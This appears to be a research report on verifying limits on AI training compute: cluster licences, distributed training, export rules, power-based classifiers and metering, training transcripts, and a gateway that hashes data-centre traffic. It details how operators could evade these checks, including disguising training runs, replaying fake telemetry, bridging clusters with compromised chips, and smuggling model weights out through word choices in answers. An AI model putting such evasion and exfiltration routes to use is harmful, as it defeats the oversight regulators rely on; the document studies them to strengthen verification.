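Chips in large clusters fail often. Avraham and colleagues cite a 54-day run in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly because of faults in GPUs or their memory. At that rate, a fixed set of 256 chips would be interrupted about every eight days. Not all of these interruptions would require a new chip, but a set whose chips could never be replaced would soon shrink.

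Operators therefore need a way to replace broken chips, but a developer could abuse it by reporting working chips as broken to get more. The regulator could cancel the old chip's link keys before approving the new one, or require the operator to hand over the old chip. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

They also describe a more serious attack, in which a few compromised chips act as bridges between clusters. In data-parallel training, each cluster trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the clusters regularly average their changes to it. Only these averages have to cross between clusters, so one compromised chip in each might be enough to link them.

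Suppose a developer divides 5,000 chips into 20 permitted clusters of 250. It would have to tamper with all 5,000 chips to get around a licence, but might need to tamper with only 20 to join the clusters. An inspector who opened 20 of the 5,000 at random would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding one that had been tampered with. Inspectors would do better to start with the cables that leave each cluster, since every link between clusters needs one.

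### Training over ordinary internet connections

A developer may not need compromised chips if the permitted slow connections are fast enough. Ordinary data-parallel training shares changes after every step, which would take far too long over the internet. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each cluster trains separately for many steps before sharing its accumulated changes. Later versions also compress what they send.

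Recent projects have shown that this works for models of a useful size. The totals in the table use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) used in training.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |
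| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed contributors' updates more than 146-fold. Contributors computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The resulting model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 was by then an old model, but the slow connections clearly hadn't prevented a working result.

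Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained with their Agora system, is smaller but more awkward for regulators. Its training reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, although machines joined and left throughout the 40-day run. Each machine held only part of the model, so no participant had all the weights. This protects the model from the machines' owners, but an inspector who seized one machine would also find only a fragment. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports quality comparable to ordinary training even when hardware keeps failing. Such a run could probably survive the closure of some of its sites.

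*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the biggest models of the time. The computation used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the biggest models, and at those rates they would take five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks it is technically feasible to train a frontier model over the internet, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips this decade. It expects the richest companies to avoid this method because they can afford more efficient data centres.

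A cluster limit would give a rich company a reason to accept the inefficiency of splitting a training run across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company that can't get enough electricity in one place could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A regulator could easily find sites of that size, but would have a harder time with a company that splits its chips into clusters too small to attract attention.

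### How slow would the connections have to be?

Rahman modelled that case using the strictest limit in the literature, which would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The simulated developer keeps every cluster below the limit, connects them at 100 megabits a second, slower than many home connections, and takes up to two years. The hardware would cost $1.6 million to pass 10²⁴ operations, $31 million to pass 10²⁵ (about three times the cost of using a single cluster), and $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶.

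The resulting models would be worse than these totals suggest, because small clusters have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ in a single cluster. The simulator also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. The $3.8 billion figure is therefore much less certain than the $1.6 million one, which is for a run that needs only two clusters.

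Rahman expects fixed sets to block the communication that DiLoCo needs. O'Gara and colleagues seem to disagree, as they worry that better distributed training will let developers get around the sets. Whether developers can do so depends on how much data a set may exchange with the outside, and Rahman's estimates for a run of 10²⁵ operations show how much this limit matters.

| Connection of each cluster (megabits a second) | Clusters needed | Hardware cost |
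|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

A fixed set limited to 100 megabits a second would hardly hinder the developer, but a limit of 10 would make the run about 90 times as expensive. Rahman rejects limits imposed by internet providers, because anyone who can afford such hardware can also buy a faster connection. A limit inside the chips would be harder to avoid, though a compromised chip could still relay data past it.

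Such a slow connection would affect honest customers unequally. Ten megabits a second can carry roughly 400 pages of text each second, so a chatbot for the hospital's staff would work well, but a 500-megabyte scan would take nearly seven minutes to arrive. Limiting only the data leaving a cluster might solve this, since the hospital sends large scans in and gets short answers back, whereas every cluster in a training run has to send out its updates.

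Licences would still work against distributed training, because they don't depend on how the chips are connected. The $31 million run uses 544 chips for about two years and would need about 13,400 thirty-day licences. A regulator would probably notice if they all went to one company. To avoid this, the developer could divide the run among several cloud companies, a tactic that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring". The cloud companies could detect it only by sharing information about their customers, so the regulator would gain accuracy but customers would have less privacy.

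Existing chips leave another gap. Rahman notes that fixed sets and licences can't be added to many chips already in use, and a developer could combine those chips with newer ones in the same run.

The regulator could also tighten the limit. Rahman recommends counting memory as well as speed, because a cluster of 50 older A100 chips is no faster than 16 H100s but has more than three times the memory, so it can train a larger model. Registering every cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ run by about half. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests trying a memory limit first and lowering the permitted cluster size only if that fails, because smaller limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

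The limit in Rahman's study is already low enough to affect ordinary customers. Based on Rahman's figures for Nvidia's Blackwell racks, eight of those chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory and more computing power than 16 H100s, so a hospital that bought one eight-GPU Blackwell server would have to register it.

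## How much do power and usage readings reveal?

The hospital would have to register its new server only because the limit is based on speed and memory rather than on what the server does. To exempt it, a regulator needs some evidence of what the server is used for. Data centres already collect a lot of information that might provide this evidence, including billing records.

To charge its customers, a cloud company has to record who they are, which chips they rent and for how long. Ansari says clouds also already keep data on network layout, power draw and network traffic, and rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. The company can collect all of this data without looking inside a customer's workload.

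These records are enough to show that the hospital is far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its dozen chips, running for a four-hour afternoon, use 48 chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run). Reaching the threshold would take almost 7 million chip-hours at the speed assumed in the first section, and about 1.4 million even at an H100's top speed. A cloud provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold, a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes.

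The records reveal less about the developer, because chip-hours, like clock cycles, don't show whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. Each set of records also covers only one cloud company, and there are no billing records for a developer that uses its own chips.

### A rule about who the customer is

A regulator can check only whom a job is for, without asking what the job does. The United States took this approach in a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third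 countries to get around the existing restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

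A cloud company can apply this test with its sales records and some research into who owns its customers. Customers have to disclose who owns them but nothing about their work. An earlier US rule, from January 2026, also relies on identity. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries and describe how the buyer checks its own customers.

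The test is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Chips that analyse scans for a Chinese-owned hospital seem to count towards the limit just like chips that train a model, while an American developer's illegal training run doesn't count at all. A front company could also hide the real customer, and no reading from the chips would reveal the deception. Morrison Foerster mentions a "commercial recommender exception" which, judging by its name, depends on the type of job. If so, a cloud provider that relies on the exception will need some evidence of what its customer is running.

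### How training looks from outside

When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the power draw briefly dips. The cycle repeats throughout the run, and a classifier can learn to recognise it.

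*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings Nvidia GPUs already provide. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and how busy the chip was. The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a stretch of readings, usually 30 seconds long, comes from training.

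Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 rather than using readings from the chip. They measured the current 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their recordings cover 17 language models and 25 other types of activity, from sorting numbers to idling.

| | Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | External probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
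|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in one machine | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404, of which 421 disguised | 1,610, of which 680 disguised |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% (undisguised jobs only) |
| Detection of disguises the classifier had not seen | 92.2% on average over 20 types | At least 99% for three of four types |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 42.6% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an extra rule |

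Both teams tried to disguise training runs by slowing them down, breaking them up, mixing them with other jobs or, in Rahman and Tajdari's study, imitating other kinds of computing. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs missed some of these disguises almost every time. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. It then detected every disguise it had been trained on, so the detection rates in the table are for new disguises, which are harder to detect.

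The 42.6 per cent comes from the last round, in which the attacker had a copy of the previous classifier and could study its weaknesses. In both studies, the most effective disguise used a light form of training that changes only a small part of a model. Developers use this method to adapt finished models, so it is poorly suited to the huge runs that a limit of 10²⁵ operations is meant to catch. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were the least effective, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. This is encouraging, because a large run needs thousands of GPUs, but neither team tested more than one machine.

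Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule checks for the dip in power when the chip updates the weights. They tuned it to cause no new false alarms in their own recordings, but it caused some in recordings they had not used for tuning. Their inference examples are also narrower than real use, because the models only processed text and never generated any.

Disguising a training run slows it down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, training lost between 28.1 and 69.3 per cent of its speed. At those rates, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips would take between 40 and 94 days, and its 7 million chip-hours would grow to between 10 and 23 million. The extra chip-hours make a developer that hides from the classifier easier to spot in the billing records.

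### Why the operator's own readings are weak evidence

The built-in readings are trustworthy when the customer is the suspect and the cloud company is honest, because the cloud takes them through software that the customer can't reach. Confidential mode doesn't necessarily prevent the cloud from taking these readings, since Asad and Grunseid could still read power draw and activity on a protected GPU.

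If the cloud company is the suspect, it also controls the software that reports the readings. It could make up plausible values, or record a week of readings from ordinary inference and send them again while its chips train an illegal model. No improvement to the classifier would catch the replay, because the readings would come from real inference.

Rahman and Tajdari list three necessary protections. The readings would have to come from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter. The chip would have to sign them together with a fresh random number. The classifier would need secure boot, or the operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference. All of this requires new work from the chip maker and again depends on a key that the operator can't steal.

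An external probe measures power without relying on the chip's software. The operator can still change the power draw, but only by changing what the chip does, which slows it down. However, the auditor has to install the probe inside the operator's building and keep anyone from moving it or interfering with its signal. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous on-site monitoring. That is practical for a few suspicious machines, but guarding a probe on each of 10,000 chips would be a large undertaking.

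### How much work can a power meter miss?

A regulator could try to estimate the amount of computation from the energy used, without a classifier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation this method could miss. It assumes a perfect meter that the operator cannot tamper with, and an operator that runs the work it declares but may secretly run more.

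The meter shows only total energy, and the energy per operation varies with choices the operator makes. On an Nvidia A100, changing the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 13, and changing the values of the numbers changed it by a factor of nearly 2. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers because fewer transistors switch.

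Suppose the operator declares *D* operations. An honest operation of the declared kind costs at most *a* joules and at least *b*, and the cheapest hidden operation costs *c*. The chip also uses some energy when it does no work at all, and *U* is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible values for this overhead. The verifier has to accept any total up to *a* × *D* plus the highest overhead, since an honest operator might use that much. A cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at *b* × *D* plus the lowest overhead, and spends the difference on hidden work:

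hidden operations ≤ ((*a* − *b*) × *D* + *U*) / *c*.

It helps to express this as a share of *M*, the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at full speed in the declared format. If *h* = *D*/*M* is the share of the machine that the declared work uses, the energy limit becomes

*h* × (*a* − *b*)/*c* + *U*/(*c* × *M*).

The more work the operator declares, the more energy it can hide. But the hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which is a share 1 − *h* of the total. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

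(1 − *h*) × γ.

The true maximum can't exceed either limit, so the verifier can use the smaller one.

Take a machine that is half used for declared work in a 16-bit format. An A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast, so γ = 2 and the capacity limit is ½ × 2 = 1. In the idle half of the time, the operator could hide as many operations as the entire machine could perform in the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues measured *a* = 2.19, *b* = 1.10 and *c* = 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the overhead adds about 0.26. The energy limit is therefore

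½ × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.33.

The capacity limit is smaller, so the answer is 1. The worst case for the verifier comes when the declared work uses 42 per cent of the machine, where the two limits are equal at 1.16.

This figure assumes that the verifier knows the total energy and has checked the declared number format, but has no other information. It is a ceiling, because the calculation sets every quantity to the cheat's advantage at once, and the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which are useless. To test what a cheat could achieve in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a dishonest one that used the same total energy. The dishonest job hid work that used 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while its declared work used about 0.22. The real worst case for this verifier lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

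The ceiling falls if the verifier knows or can assume more about the hidden work. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work should take, from re-running it, with the chip's clock and use of memory also observed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model jobs measured in the study | 0.071 |
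| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

The second row is the hardest to achieve. Re-running the job shows how much energy it uses on the verifier's chips, and the calculation assumes that the operator's chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. The verifier also needs to know the operator's clock speed, since a chip at a lower clock speed and voltage uses less energy for the same work. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one the ceiling stays at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what the cheat wants, so a meter can't confirm it.

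A less demanding assumption is that anyone secretly training a leading model will use a 16-bit format, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely. This assumption alone lowers the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.66.

If the results for one chip held for a building with 10,000 A100s, which Kimpson and colleagues don't claim, an operator could hide 10²⁵ operations in 32 days at a share of 1.16, in three months at 0.41 and in 21 months at 0.059. A power meter alone is therefore weak evidence against a determined operator. The result also weakens Rahman and Tajdari's argument that an operator can't avoid the energy that training requires. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text, but the operator can partly control how much energy each operation uses.

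### The kind of job and its size

Classifying a job and limiting its size are different tasks, even when both rely on measurements from the same power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp look for a repeating pattern in the current. Two jobs can use the same energy in an hour but have different patterns, so a classifier may recognise training even when total energy use looks normal. But the pattern from a single chip doesn't show how many other chips belong to the same run or when the run started, so a student's experiment and an illegal training run might look alike for five seconds.

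Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy, so their result puts an upper limit on the number of hidden operations but doesn't show whether the hidden work is training, inference or multiplication by zero. They note that the rhythm of the power draw could help identify the kind of work, but that this needs different methods.

To enforce a rule against training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a regulator needs to know both how much computing a customer did and how much of it was training. Chip-hours can provide a rough upper limit on a run's size, and a classifier can show which of those hours were spent on training. Suppose the developer's 5,000 chips worked for two months and the classifier labelled 30 per cent of their time as training. That would be about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations, well below the threshold. If the classifier had missed half of the training, the total would be 6 ×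 10²⁴, which is still legal. The regulator therefore doesn't need a perfect classifier for a customer this far below the limit, but it might for one close to it.

### What similar signals have exposed

Customers have reason to be wary of these readings, because researchers have used related signals to steal models and text. The amount each attack recovered depended heavily on how close the attacker could get.

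Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered the weights of a two-layer neural network from the electromagnetic radiation of a GPU. They knew the network's inputs and placed a probe directly above the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots, sampling the signal 20 billion times a second. In a separate, exploratory test, they measured an RTX 4090 graphics card from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a language model. The signal still contained traces of what the card was doing, including how many tokens it generated. This is far from copying a model with billions of weights, but it shows that a locked room with a window can still leak information about a workload.

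*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) shows that text can be recovered from a record of which parts of a language model processed it. Many large language models are a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. In the model studied, each of 24 layers used four of 32 experts for every token. From these selections alone, a second neural network reconstructed 91.2 per cent of the tokens in short passages. Adding random errors to the selections made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

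The attack needed the choices from all 24 layers, and 100 million tokens of training text for which the researchers knew both the words and the choices. They suggest that power draw or radiation might expose the choices, but they did not get them from a power reading themselves. They cite Ding and colleagues, who inferred the choices from a GPU's performance counters, the kind of reading that confidential mode switches off.

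| Recovered | Access the attacker needed |
|---|---|
| Weights of a two-layer network (Horvath and colleagues) | A probe on the bare chip, known inputs, 20 billion samples a second |
| Traces of a language model's activity (Horvath and colleagues) | An antenna one metre from the graphics card |
| Most of the text in short passages (Nuriyev and Kulp) | Every expert choice for every token, and a large set of matched examples |

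Nine readings a second are much less revealing. Even if each contained 16 bits, they would add up to only 144 bits a second. A GPU that serves many users may process a thousand tokens a second, which leaves about a seventh of a bit per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the expert choices contain up to 206 bits per token. The slow readings therefore can't contain the text of a patient's record, though they could show when the hospital is busy and perhaps roughly how large its model is.

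The external probe deserves more caution. At 10 million samples a second, its signal can carry much more information than whether a chip is training a model. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Maia and colleagues found in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable can reveal a neural network's structure. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the field in much the same place. Nobody seems to have recovered patients' records or a large model's weights this way, but a developer could reasonably object to a regulator storing the raw signal.

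### What false alarms cost

For most customers, the greater privacy risk is probably the investigation that follows a false alarm. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 lawful jobs, each for a different customer, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. The regulator then has 100 innocent customers to investigate. If the classifier also catches the only illegal run, 100 of the 101 flagged customers are innocent. An investigator may ask them for logs, code or samples of data, which could expose patient records even though the original reading contained none.

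Real error rates may be higher. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari's rate, for all nine readings combined, is 3.06 per cent, which would mean flagging about 300 innocent customers. That rate applies to each 30-second stretch, and the hospital's four-hour job contains 480 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, about 15 stretches would look like training. The regulator should therefore act only when most of a long record looks suspicious. This won't help a customer whose lawful job resembles training all the time.

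A correct result can also lead to a needless investigation. If the hospital adapts a small model to its own scans, that is training, and a good classifier will flag it. Most training is legal, so a regulator that investigated every flag would mainly investigate people who had done nothing wrong.

Checking the size of each job first avoids most of this. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs have used enough chip-hours to come near the threshold, the regulator can ignore the rest. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would then wrongly flag an average of one job every two rounds of checks, instead of 100 per round. The hospital would be ruled out before anybody classified its work. The remaining customers are large developers, which can better afford an investigation but also have more valuable secrets. A developer could try to stay below the size limit by splitting its run among many accounts,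 so the cloud provider would have to add up usage across all accounts with the same owner.

The regulator can also choose how sure the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer fewer. Whoever sets this threshold decides how many innocent customers face questions, so customers have an interest in seeing it published.

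### Sending less to the regulator

The simplest way to reduce what the readings expose is to take fewer of them. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, their accuracy on undisguised jobs fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Most of the useful signal lies at low frequencies. But slower readings make some disguises harder to detect, because the dip used in Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule can be too short to show up at one reading a second. A regulator could use slow readings for everyone and a fast probe only for customers it already has reason to suspect.

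Classifying the readings on site protects customers better, because the raw signal never leaves the building. The classifier could run in the chip's firmware or in a sealed box attached to the probe. An H100 operator would then hold no new information about its customers, and the regulator would receive only labels. But the regulator needs to know that the operator hasn't changed the box, and the hospital needs to know that it doesn't store or send the signal.

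Even the labels can reveal more than the regulator needs. A label every 30 seconds would show when the developer was training, including every pause. A single weekly answer, such as whether training hours have passed an agreed number, would hide that schedule and still let the regulator enforce the rule.

A regulator that receives less data can check less afterwards. A customer who wants to dispute an alarm also has no evidence to work with if the device reports only a yes-or-no answer. The device could keep the raw readings in encrypted form for a few months and give the regulator only their hash. In a dispute, the customer could agree to decrypt the readings from the relevant hours, and the regulator could check them against the hash. But stored readings can also be stolen or demanded by a court, so the hospital might prefer that the device delete them, even though it then couldn't use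 them to clear its name.

Customers will want to inspect the classifier's code to confirm that it sends only the agreed answer, but this openness can also help cheats evade it. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, attackers who could study the classifier evaded it up to 94 per cent of the time until the researchers retrained it. A regulator could publish the program but keep secret the numbers that the classifier learned in training. Customers could then verify what the program is able to send, while cheats would have to guess what it detects.

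## Can a detailed rule be checked without revealing data or models?

Power readings can suggest that a customer trained a model, and billing records show roughly how large the run could have been. Some possible rules depend on what the model learned from or what it can do, which neither source shows. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests that a verifier might want to know whether the training text included code for breaking into computers, how much of the training used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), or whether the finished model passed a set score on certain tests. To check such a rule, a person or machine has to examine the developer's data, settings or weights, and the developer won't hand them to a regulator.

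In most proposed solutions, the operator keeps detailed records of its jobs and gives the verifier a hash of each record as a commitment. The verifier later picks some of the commitments at random, and the operator takes the matching records to a protected facility. A computer there confirms that the records fit the hashes, re-runs that part of the work and compares the results. Only a verdict, such as "match" or "no match", leaves the facility. The operator has to keep every record accurate because it can't predict which ones the verifier will pick.

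### Training transcripts

Shavit applied this pattern to training. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, which contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, firmware briefly freezes a chip and hashes the part of the model in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in fake weights just before each one. An inspector who later finds one of these hashes on a chip can demand the transcript of the run that produced it.

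The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. It picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and has the facility re-run only the training between them. If *W* is the second checkpoint in the transcript and *W*′ is the result of the re-run, the transcript passes when

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε,

where the left side measures how far apart the two sets of weights are and ε is a small tolerance. This happens on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The same cluster can then run programs that check the rule itself, for example by searching the training data or testing the final model.

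A verifier still has to inspect chips to collect the hashes. At a company that owns 100,000 chips, it would have to inspect about 770 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reaches twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The hardest problem is a fake transcript. A developer could claim, for instance, that a hash came from the random starting weights of a run that hadn't begun. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate starting weights from a short number with a known program, so that the verifier can reproduce them. Developers could also be required to commit to their data and settings before the run, when they can't know which weights the chip will later hash. Committing in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning that generates its training data during the run. Shavit's design builds on a method that researchers had already fooled, and Shavit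 left a provably secure version as an open problem.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds constraints that make a transcript harder to fake. If the verifier has a separate estimate of how much the operator's chips computed, it may be able to assume that a cheat had no more computing power to fake a transcript than the declared run would have needed. The verifier can also test whether the model improved at the rate known scaling laws predict, and look for "glueing", in which a cheat presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run. These checks don't rule out a fake, but they might deter a covert attacker.

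### A gateway that hashes all traffic

A transcript of one run doesn't show that the operator declared every run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a design for a Secure Gateway Device, which would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator could still run a secret job inside but would struggle to get the results out, because the verifier could require the operator to match any outgoing message to a declared job. Nobody has built the hardware yet.

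Customers' messages normally reach a data centre encrypted, and equipment at its edge decrypts them. The device sits between that equipment and the network that leads to the chips. If a message stays encrypted past this point, as it would for a hospital that uses a TEE, the device hashes the encrypted version. The operator must keep the keys so that the verification facility can decrypt the message later.

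The device also has to remove hidden data that the hashes would miss. Every network message has a header, and the sender can choose some of its fields freely. For example, a server opening a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits of stolen data. The device overwrites such fields with random values, keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program, and sets unused padding to zero. It also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry data too.

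If one side chose the random values alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side's equipment therefore picks a number and commits to it with a hash before either reveals its choice, so neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The device then combines the two numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The two sides check each other's equipment with optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a fibre in two without any processor or software. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes and sends them out through a splitter, which gives the operator a copy. The operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so the operator can watch this link but not interfere with it. The hashes then pass through the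 operator's own timing device, so that the verifier's processor can't signal by sending them early or late. Another splitter after the timing device lets the verifier confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Both sides also watch the cleaned traffic to check that it contains the agreed random values.

Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the physics of light. Rival states that could never agree on one trusted chip might accept this arrangement.

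Very short messages are as easy to guess from their hashes as the "yes" or "no" answer in the first section. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time in a standard wrapper, and each token comes from a vocabulary of only about 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 network packets together.

The operator must also store everything it might have to produce later. For 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The loss of privacy may be more serious, because an operator that would otherwise have deleted the hospital's requests has to keep them for a year.

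Several routes remain open even if the device works perfectly.

| Remaining route | Estimated capacity | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in a model's answers | 40 megabits a second with 200,000 busy GPUs | More exact re-runs |
| Fake hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates |
| Opening and closing connections | Low, but not measured | None specified |
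| Messages hidden in customers' requests | Unlimited | Rewrite requests without changing their meaning |
| Radio, power lines or heat | Outside the device's reach | Physical monitoring of the building |

Of the routes out through the device, the first is by far the largest. At 40 megabits a second, it would take under three days to send a one-terabyte model out of the building. This assumes the worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the attacker controls all the answers.

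### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting chips at random. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,200 checks will find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. That chance is the same for a million records or a trillion. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and the verifier needs 32,000 checks to reach 96 per cent.

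Random checks work well against cheating that continues for months, but much less well against a single theft. In the 100,000-GPU example, one terabyte is about 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic. If an operator smuggled out a one-terabyte model in false records in one day, 3,200 checks of that day's traffic would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding a false record. The same number of checks spread over the year's traffic would have only about a 0.25 per cent chance. The verifier has to decide how quickly it needs to notice a theft, and take a full sample in each period of that length.

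The formula also holds only if the re-run never makes a mistake. If it detects only half of the false records, the chance that 3,200 checks find misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records falls from 96 to 80 per cent. If one honest record in a thousand fails by accident, the same checks produce about three false accusations.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests they process together, so the hospital's answer can change slightly when another customer sends requests at the same time.

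Tiny rounding differences can change a word in a language model's output. The model gives each possible next token a score. In one common method, the server adds a random bonus to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The bonuses come from a number called a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can recalculate them. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can still reverse their order.

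The verifier feeds the original answer through the model and checks, at each position, which token the seed would have selected given the preceding tokens. It doesn't generate a new answer because one changed token can alter everything after it. Hardware typically processes tokens three to five times as fast this way as when it generates an answer, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

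*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how often honest re-runs differ. On four open models, 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, and 41 to 87 per cent of complete answers contained at least one difference. A rule requiring an exact match would have rejected most honest answers from three of the four models.

The verifier therefore has to allow some differences. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether harmless rounding explains them or whether the operator used a different model, number format or settings. Rinberg and colleagues report that the method can detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A modest tolerance does little to help an operator hide a swap of the whole model.

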